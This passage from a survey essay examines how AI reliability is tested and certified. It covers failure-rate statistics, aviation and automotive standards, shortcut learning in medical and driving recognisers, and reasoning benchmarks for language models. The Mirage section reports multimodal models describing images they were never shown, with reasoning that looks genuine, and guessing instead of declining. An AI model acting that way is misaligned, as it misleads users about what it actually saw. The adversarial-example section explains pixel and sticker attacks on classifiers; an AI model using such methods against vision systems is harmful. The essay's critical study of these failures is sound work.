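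Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of future success directly. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for *t₀* hours without failing has a probability of *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) of running for another *t*. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. A stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior belief. If the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and testers can run the system for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe before they start that it meets the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining test results with other evidence, such as a developer's good record, raises confidence only modestly.

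Cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers kill people far more often than airliners suffer catastrophic failures. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95 per cent confidence, and how long this would take 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour.

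| Claim | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The death rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

Even 5 billion miles would give only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the 20 per cent improvement. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the equivalent of the first claim for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered more than 200 million miles, but much of that distance was in public service, and the evidence was supposed to come before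 public service began.

Rare situations need tests of their own. To show that a car fails to give way to no more than 1 per cent of people wheeling bicycles, testers need about 300 encounters with no failures. If one in 10,000 people crossing the road is wheeling a bicycle, the car would have to meet about 3 million people crossing to have that many encounters. Testers could stage 300 crossings on a track in a few days, but the result would apply to real streets only if the staged crossings resembled real ones in lighting, clothing, speed and anything else that affects the recogniser. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users, and that there was then no known way to convert a result from one environment to another.

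### What certifiers accept instead

Certifiers mostly accept evidence about how developers built and checked the software instead of a measured failure rate. For conventional aircraft software, developers write requirements, trace each line of code to a requirement and test against it, with more checks where a failure would be more serious. DO-178C, the main standard for such software, contains no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but with a warning that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

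Evidence about the development process has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded on all *n* projects where it was used. For someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected probability that it will succeed on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92 per cent after ten successes.

Learned software does not fit the traditional process because developers infer its functions from data instead of coding them from requirements (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). For example, no line of code corresponds to "recognise a person wheeling a bicycle". EASA addresses this with *learning assurance*, which adds checks on the training data and the learning process to the usual development steps. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities,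 EASA (2026) says it expects applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, test for generalisation and robustness, and monitor performance after approval.

EASA also classes logic- and knowledge-based systems as AI, defining them as systems that draw inferences from a logic or knowledge base. It defines hybrid AI as any mixture of this approach with machine learning or statistical methods. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, explains that ordinary software rules are not enough for logic-based AI because its engine draws conclusions that nobody wrote down. Checkers therefore have to examine the knowledge base for correctness and completeness, much as they examine training data. The post also describes the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for tracing outputs to requirements. An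 applicant shows that an output occurred within conditions the system was built to handle, even if no one can identify the rule that produced it.

None of these rules is binding yet, and those for learned systems are the furthest along. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work with them, while knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems will be covered later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A separate concept paper, open for comment until August 2026, covers symbolic AI, reinforcement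 learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

The aviation industry's standard is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on it since 2019. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the two bodies expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. It covers only machine learning, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

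In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), who are developing their own hybrid system, see a common pattern in guidance for aviation, nuclear and space systems. As they read it, an independent monitor checks what the learned component proposes, hard limits constrain it, and a person can override it. They acknowledge that their sources range from draft rules to research papers and do not form a single certification regime.

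Standards for road vehicles divide failures by cause. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, which would include a recogniser with no category for a person wheeling a bicycle. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and requires developers to search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components, with guidance on data, testing, monitoring and the written argument that the system is safe.

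One-time approval is weak evidence of safety if conditions keep changing. The Royal Statistical Society's *Regulating AI* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring because performance can drift and frequent updates change how a system behaves. Strictly, an update also resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, unless the developer can show that the change could not have affected the tested behaviour.

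## Experiments on how trained recognisers fail

Failure-free testing shows how rarely a recogniser is wrong, but not why it is right. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer right. Suppose nearly every cyclist in a car maker's training images is riding in a painted bicycle lane. A network could learn to report "cyclist" whenever the paint is present, and it would score well on test images from the same streets.

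An experimenter can check for this by testing the network in a town without painted lanes. If the score falls, the network relied on something about the old streets, but not necessarily the paint, because the new town may also differ in its weather or its bicycles. A more specific test is to erase the paint from an image, or add it under a pedestrian, and leave the rest of the image alone. Since any edit might disturb a network, a good experiment also makes edits of the same size elsewhere in the image for comparison. An experimenter with no particular feature in mind can have a program search for a tiny change to the pixels that alters the network's answer.

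### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

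Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would therefore score 0.861. That ranking is useless within a single hospital, where the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

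Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use such clues by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
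| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained on data in which the hospital predicted the disease did better at the hospitals they were trained on and worse in Indiana. This gap almost vanished when the hospital didn't predict the disease. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the design makes it hard to attribute the gap to anything except how pneumonia cases were split between the training hospitals.

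DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single hospital. Many COVID-19 detectors of the time had likewise learned from positive and negative images that came from different places. The network lost half of its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. They also edited individual images.

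They then took one positive and one negative image and swapped the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

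DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. The patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on position would keep part of its score at the new hospital. A shortcut can't be ruled out just because the score holds steady, although a fall in the score is evidence of one.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes COVID-19 networks that could still exploit differences between data sources after researchers had removed known shortcuts by eliminating large age differences and cropping the images to the lungs. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, a systematic review of models for detecting COVID-19 from chest images found that none was of potential clinical use.

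In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues argued that many failures of neural networks, including the pneumonia result, share this cause. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They recommended that developers routinely test on cases where the likely shortcuts no longer work.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the standard illustration in 2014. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change too small for a person to notice, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

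They attributed this to the number of pixels. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly true for very small changes. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is one brightness step out of 255, the score rises by about 6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by roughly 400. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. A network can therefore cope well with camera noise and still be easy to fool deliberately.

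An attacker can fool a classifier by altering the object itself, without access to the image's pixels. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The main defence is to train on altered images. This protects against changes of the type and size used in training, but usually makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Verifiers like those in the annual competition can then sometimes prove that no change within a given limit alters the label, but a sticker is well outside the usual limits.

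### Where scale has helped

For years the standard test of natural robustness was ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise, fog and similar effects. Recent models do well on it, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these models learned from billions of web images, many of them already blurred or noisy. The models' high scores may therefore reflect earlier exposure to similar distortions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

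Li and colleagues invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image. Early studies of this type had found that people did far better than models, but here the best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three.

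The models still lost a lot of accuracy. One large model correctly sorted 99.8 per cent of undistorted images into 16 categories, but only 45.2 per cent of the tiled images and 24.6 per cent of those with stickers. After training on the distortions, it correctly sorted 80.6 per cent of the tiled images and 67.4 per cent of those with stickers, so the distorted images still contained much of the information it had failed to use. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 means that two observers' errors coincide only by chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, agreement between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. A safety driver's sense of which scenes are difficult is therefore a poor guide to where the car's recogniser will fail.

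Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that more data and larger models will not fix this weakness, because neural networks have no built-in mechanism for handling situations unlike their training data. The strong version of this claim is hard to reconcile with models that match people on distortions almost certainly absent from their training data. A weaker version, that scale offers no general solution, fits the results better. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, describes similar results from older benchmarks, where scale and more varied training images helped with some changes but no single method helped with all.

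### Medical questions without the image

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, may be able to use a different kind of shortcut, answering a question about an image from the wording alone. Gu, Fu and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) with multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They removed the images from 743 questions, and looked separately at 175 that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. For another 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

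| Questions | Image | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 743 general | Original | 80.9% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 66.9% |
| 743 general | Removed | 67.6% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 37.3% |
| 175 that need the image | Original | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 46.3% |
| 175 that need the image | Removed | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 3.4% |
| 40 with a swapped image | Original | 83.3% | 80.8% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
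| 40 with a swapped image | Swapped | 51.7% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o's 3.4 per cent is arguably the best result in its row, because the model mostly refused to answer without the image. The newer models answered anyway and were right almost twice as often as expected by chance. To find out how, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20 per cent, the rate expected by chance, which suggests that it had been using the original set of options to find the answer. With the image present, the same change raised its score to 90.9 per cent.

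Two of the other results are weaker evidence. With the options shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image but eight more with it, so much of the difference may be noise. In the swapped-image test, the new images may have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The models also chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, so they were clearly not ignoring it.

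Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found the same pattern in later models. Without images, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks. The models often described the missing image in detail, and their written reasoning looked no different from reasoning about a real one. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It outscored every leading multimodal model on the held-out test, and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

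The usual check for questions that can be answered without their images is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when it received only the question, so the check misses some shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues instead deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscope-image benchmark fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

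That fall exaggerates the problem, because the method also deletes lucky guesses. Three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49 per cent of questions. Deleting those questions leaves the ones they all guessed wrong, so a score can fall below chance. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains mathematically why a model might learn to ignore images. Training reduces a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers. Removing the images raises the lowest possible loss by the amount of information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question's wording nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image can achieve almost as low a loss as one that uses it, so training does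 little to make the model use images. Across ten subject areas, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

If a model answers correctly without the image, the benchmark score can't establish that the model can read an X-ray. But a correct answer without the image doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when there is one, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison only as a proxy.

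### Driving scenes, weather and clothing

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that this shortcut can look like robustness. They gave 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes and degraded the images in 15 ways, including darkness, fog and a broken camera. Most models scored about the same as before, while people's scores fell sharply. The researchers then used completely black images. On three-option questions about how a road user was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0 per cent with the real images and 59.5 per cent with the black ones. People scored 93.3 per cent with the real images.

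The questions stated which camera had recorded the road user and where in the frame it was, and "going ahead" is the usual answer in traffic. Fog doesn't affect the answers of a model that relies on those clues. But the score of one of the larger models fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent when the images were black, so some models did use the images.

These models are now old. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tested whether ten newer ones could locate objects, not just answer questions, in rare and degraded traffic scenes. The best, including Gemini 3, beat the 2020 detector YOLOv5 by over 25 per cent on recall, the share of real objects that a system finds. They only came close to a more recent specialised detector in naturally poor visibility, and specialised detectors still placed objects more precisely under artificial distortions.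 Broad training and better conventional detectors thus both seem to help with unusual scenes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, tested complete cars at night with an adult-sized dummy in the road, dressed in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips. Ionescu (2025), in *Study*, reports that the automatic brakes of a Honda and a Mazda failed to stop for the dummy in reflective strips. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) adds that the Mazda slowed less under brighter street lighting when the dummy wore white. A Subaru stopped in every run but one, and in that run it still slowed by more than 80 per cent, so production cars can handle the task. Pedestrians in reflective strips could be in more danger from some cars than pedestrians in plain jackets. The test doesn't show whether the recogniser or a later stage of the software was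 at fault.

### Can visual features define a cyclist?

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, argue that some of these failures are unavoidable for a purely visual classifier. They define a cyclist by conceptual features, such as riding on one or more wheels and propelling them by effort. Cyclists often look alike, so appearance is a useful approximation, but it will always miss some unusual cyclists and include some people who aren't cyclists, such as someone walking with a bicycle. Checking the conceptual features could take any amount of reasoning. They conclude that a network trained only on images of objects can never be perfectly accurate, however many examples it gets.

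Salay and Czarnecki raise an objection to their own argument. A reasoning system also has to get its evidence from the image, so if it can identify a cyclist, the visual features must have been sufficient. They answer that a reasoner can check for any visual feature it has a concept for, while a cyclist classifier learns only the features typical of cyclists. If someone decorates a bicycle with flowers, the classifier may fail, but a reasoner can recognise the flowers and conclude that they make no difference.

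This answer changes the argument from the original claim that visual features are insufficient in principle to the claim that a classifier for one class can't practically learn about everything that might appear alongside it. The revised claim is plausible for a small network with a few road-user categories, but much less so for a large model that has learned from billions of captioned images and has representations of flowers, bicycles and effort. The argument also doesn't strictly apply to such a model, because it has learned some concepts from text that it might not have learned from images alone.

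The experiments only partly support this reply. Large models cope better with odd scenes and distortions, as one would expect if they had learned more general features. But the tests without images show that a model can use medical or traffic knowledge to guess, without applying it to the image. A more direct test would use unusual cyclists, such as riders of recumbents and unicycles, and things that only look like cyclists, such as a life-sized poster of one. If a model handled both as well as it handles ordinary riders, the ceiling would lose most of its practical importance.

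Part of the argument that recognisers can never be perfectly accurate applies even to large models. Some cases may need more reasoning than a network can do in a single pass, whatever features it has learned. Some images also don't contain the answer, which limits reasoners as much as recognisers. These limits don't determine the error rate, which could be one in five cases or one in a billion.

### From failures to failure rates

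Experimenters choose perturbations they expect to cause errors, so their results can't be treated as failure rates on the road. The overall rate also depends on how common each condition is. A track test can estimate how often a car fails to stop for people wearing reflective strips, but finding out how many people wear them requires a count in the street.

The score on distorted images also depends on how severe the test's designers made the distortions. Li and colleagues set their hardest level so that either people or a standard model could do no better than guess. Adversarial examples have no natural frequency, since they occur as often as somebody makes them.

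An estimate is more feasible for weather. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a method that keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and lighting together, and maps the combinations in which a detector still meets a required accuracy. Combined with weather records, such a map could show how much of the year a car would be outside its limits. The map would still need checking against real bad weather, for which data are scarce. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets, and according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), one test set of real fog contains only 101 images. A detector that made no mistakes on those images could still fail on 3 per cent of foggy scenes.

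## Experiments on whether language models reason or match patterns

Experimenters can change one feature of a written problem and leave the rest alone, as they do with images. Suppose a problem asks how long a person wheeling a bicycle at 1.4 metres per second takes to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. A language model that divides the width by the speed gets 2.5 seconds. The same method works if the person has a name, the lane is 4.2 metres wide, the facts come in a different order or the bicycle is red. A model that only matches the problem to similar ones in its training data may get these versions wrong. One test of reasoning is therefore whether a model remains accurate after changes that don't affect the logic. Another is whether its answer depends on its written steps, which experimenters can investigate by altering a step.

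The edits need checking because rewording a problem can make it harder or change its answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a framework that grades edits by severity and accepts a reworded question only if its numbers and correct answer stay the same. The framework also includes questions that can't be answered from the information given, to test whether a model declines to answer. The best-known early experiments had weaker checks, and much of the later debate about them is about the edits rather than the models.

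### New names and numbers

The questions in GSM8K, a public set of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems, may have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one with 50 combinations of names and numbers. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. They also made versions with added clauses that required extra working, and versions with a single added fact that did not affect the answer.

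| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. But GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy when names and numbers changed, and o1-preview, an early model trained to write long reasoning, handled the extra clauses well.

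The first published objection was that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. A model that gets 80 per cent of such questions right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 72 to 88 on a particular hundred. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results would not be statistically significant under that test's assumptions.

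The spread between sets of variants is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. The standard deviation was about 3 points, whereas it would be about 4 if each answer independently had a 79 per cent chance of being right. An exact method would give the same score on every set, so the model's success depended on details that shouldn't matter, but a solver that used the right method and made occasional slips would produce a similar spread.

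Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open models, with a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

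Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples given with each question. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so its errors were probably in the arithmetic rather than the plan. Gemma 2B improved when the format made it list the known quantities first, which suggests it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Llama 3 8B did worse with the new formats and often gave no answer at all. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

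A non-significant result does not prove that a model is unaffected, especially with only 100 original questions. Most models lost accuracy, which suggests a small real effect, although they all answered the same questions and probably shared much of their training data. All 20 models in the rerun were older and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Small models still have the problem. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing a name or the way a number is written can flip the answers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

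### Irrelevant facts

The largest drops in accuracy came from adding irrelevant facts to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant facts, so the replication used Opus 4.6 to write new ones. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added fact was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of 945. One rejected fact was that three of a basketball player's baskets had been reclassified from three points to two, which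 could well change his total. On the approved questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

This suggests that the models were often making a reasonable guess about why someone had mentioned a fact. But the check may have favoured the models. If the same facts confuse GPT-5.5 and the other models, removing the questions it labels ambiguous will also remove questions that the others get wrong. The second checker, Opus 4.6, agreed with it only modestly. One kept 12 per cent of the questions and the other kept 36 per cent, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero either way. A sample of 117 questions could also be too small to reveal a real drop of a few points. And some of the original examples were not very ambiguous, such as the one about small kiwis, which still count as kiwis.

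A safety-critical system has to cope with ambiguous facts, even though ambiguity is a reasonable excuse for an error in an arithmetic test. Given a report of a person pushing a bicycle that has a motor, a model could reasonably treat the motor as a sign of speed and still predict the wrong crossing time.

### Long puzzles

Puzzles let experimenters make a problem longer without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

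*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to compare models that write long reasoning with versions of the same models that don't. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better at moderate difficulty. Both scored almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

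A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if the model still follows the correct method. A model that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time will complete the 5-disk puzzle in 86 per cent of attempts, the 8-disk puzzle in 28 per cent and the 10-disk puzzle in less than 1 per cent. However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th with 12.

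Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, River Crossing, one of the other puzzles, was sometimes impossible. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a client and an agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted failures on these cases as errors. Second, models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote one that worked.

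The first objection is clearly right, but the second is weaker. Lawsen himself estimates that the complete list for 12 disks would have fitted within the limit, yet most models failed before 9 disks. He acknowledges that he ran only a few trials with programs, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall without working anything out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely. In River Crossing, however, the model reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and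 a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of workable sequences mattered more than the size of the puzzle.

### Proofs that a program can check

These puzzle results all come from models released by mid-2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better evidence of what language models can now do. The problem had been open for decades, so no model could have found the solution in its training data. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The checked proofs are symbolic inference in the full sense, even if the models found the steps by pattern recognition.

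A model can also be less reliable if a checker tests its proofs. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99 per cent, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, a user would have 500 attempted proofs, most of them wrong, and no quick way to find a valid one. A published proof therefore shows that a model can produce a long valid deduction, but not how often it does.

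Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the definitions. A checker in a car would not correct errors in grounding, the step that links symbols to real objects, either. A car at a crossing also has no time to make 500 attempts. For slower decisions, though, designers can combine language models with logical solvers.

### Abduction and induction

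Most of the experiments above test deduction, where the rules are known and a problem has one right answer. Abduction is harder to score because several explanations may be acceptable. Salimi and colleagues find that some researchers ask a model to choose the best of a few listed explanations, while others ask it to write one. Choosing is easier to score, but it does not test whether the model can generate hypotheses, and a model may pick the right option from its wording. Salimi and colleagues warn that higher accuracy on such tests does not necessarily show genuine explanatory inference. They also criticise the benchmarks for covering few subjects and for asking one question at a time, whereas a doctor can order a test and reconsider.

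Medical cases let researchers test hypothesis generation separately from final diagnosis. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported testing 21 models on 29 clinical cases. The models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possible ones. Listing possibilities is hypothesis generation, which older symbolic programs such as DXplain do from a coded knowledge base. A model can reach a final diagnosis by recognition if the case resembles a textbook description closely enough.

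The task may partly explain the gap. A list has several items to get right, while a final diagnosis has one, and doctors usually draw up the list before the most informative test results arrive. But a weakness in listing hypotheses is dangerous even if the final answer is usually correct, because the true explanation may not be listed, as happened with the car whose list included only cyclists and pedestrians.

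To test induction, an experimenter gives a model several cases that follow an unstated rule and asks about a new case. ARC-AGI-2, for example, uses pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and transform a new grid in the same way. A correct grid does not prove that the model found the intended rule, since a simpler rule may fit the same examples. In a stricter test, the experimenter asks the model to write the rule as a program and runs it on cases the model has not been given.

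Two experiments in *GSM-Symbolic* also bear on induction. In one, each question came with eight worked examples whose correct solutions ignored an irrelevant fact. A solver could have inferred the rule "ignore facts that don't affect the answer". Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In the other, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, and it improved on new questions of that length but got worse on questions with two extra clauses. If training had taught it a general method for longer problems, it should have improved on both. These were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models that proved VP ≠ VNP.

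### When longer reasoning does harm

Written reasoning lets a model use more computation, but on easy problems the extra words can be a disadvantage. Shojaee and colleagues examined every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With one to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, so later proposals were less accurate. With five to seven disks, later proposals were slightly more accurate. With eight or more, almost none were correct.

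Studies that compare long and short answers can mislead, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids much of this problem. Shojaee and colleagues did this and also let both versions generate the same total amount of text, so the version without reasoning could make more attempts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the two versions were about equally likely to find a right answer at least once, although the reasoning versions did better on harder sets. But a system that has to act must choose one of its attempts, and without a checker it may choose a wrong one.

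More reasoning may also make a model less likely to say it doesn't know. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with questions that were unanswerable, incomplete or based on false premises. Training models to reason made them decline to answer 24 per cent less often on average. Similarly, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer the medical questions with missing images, while the newer reasoning models guessed. But those models also differed in many other ways, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

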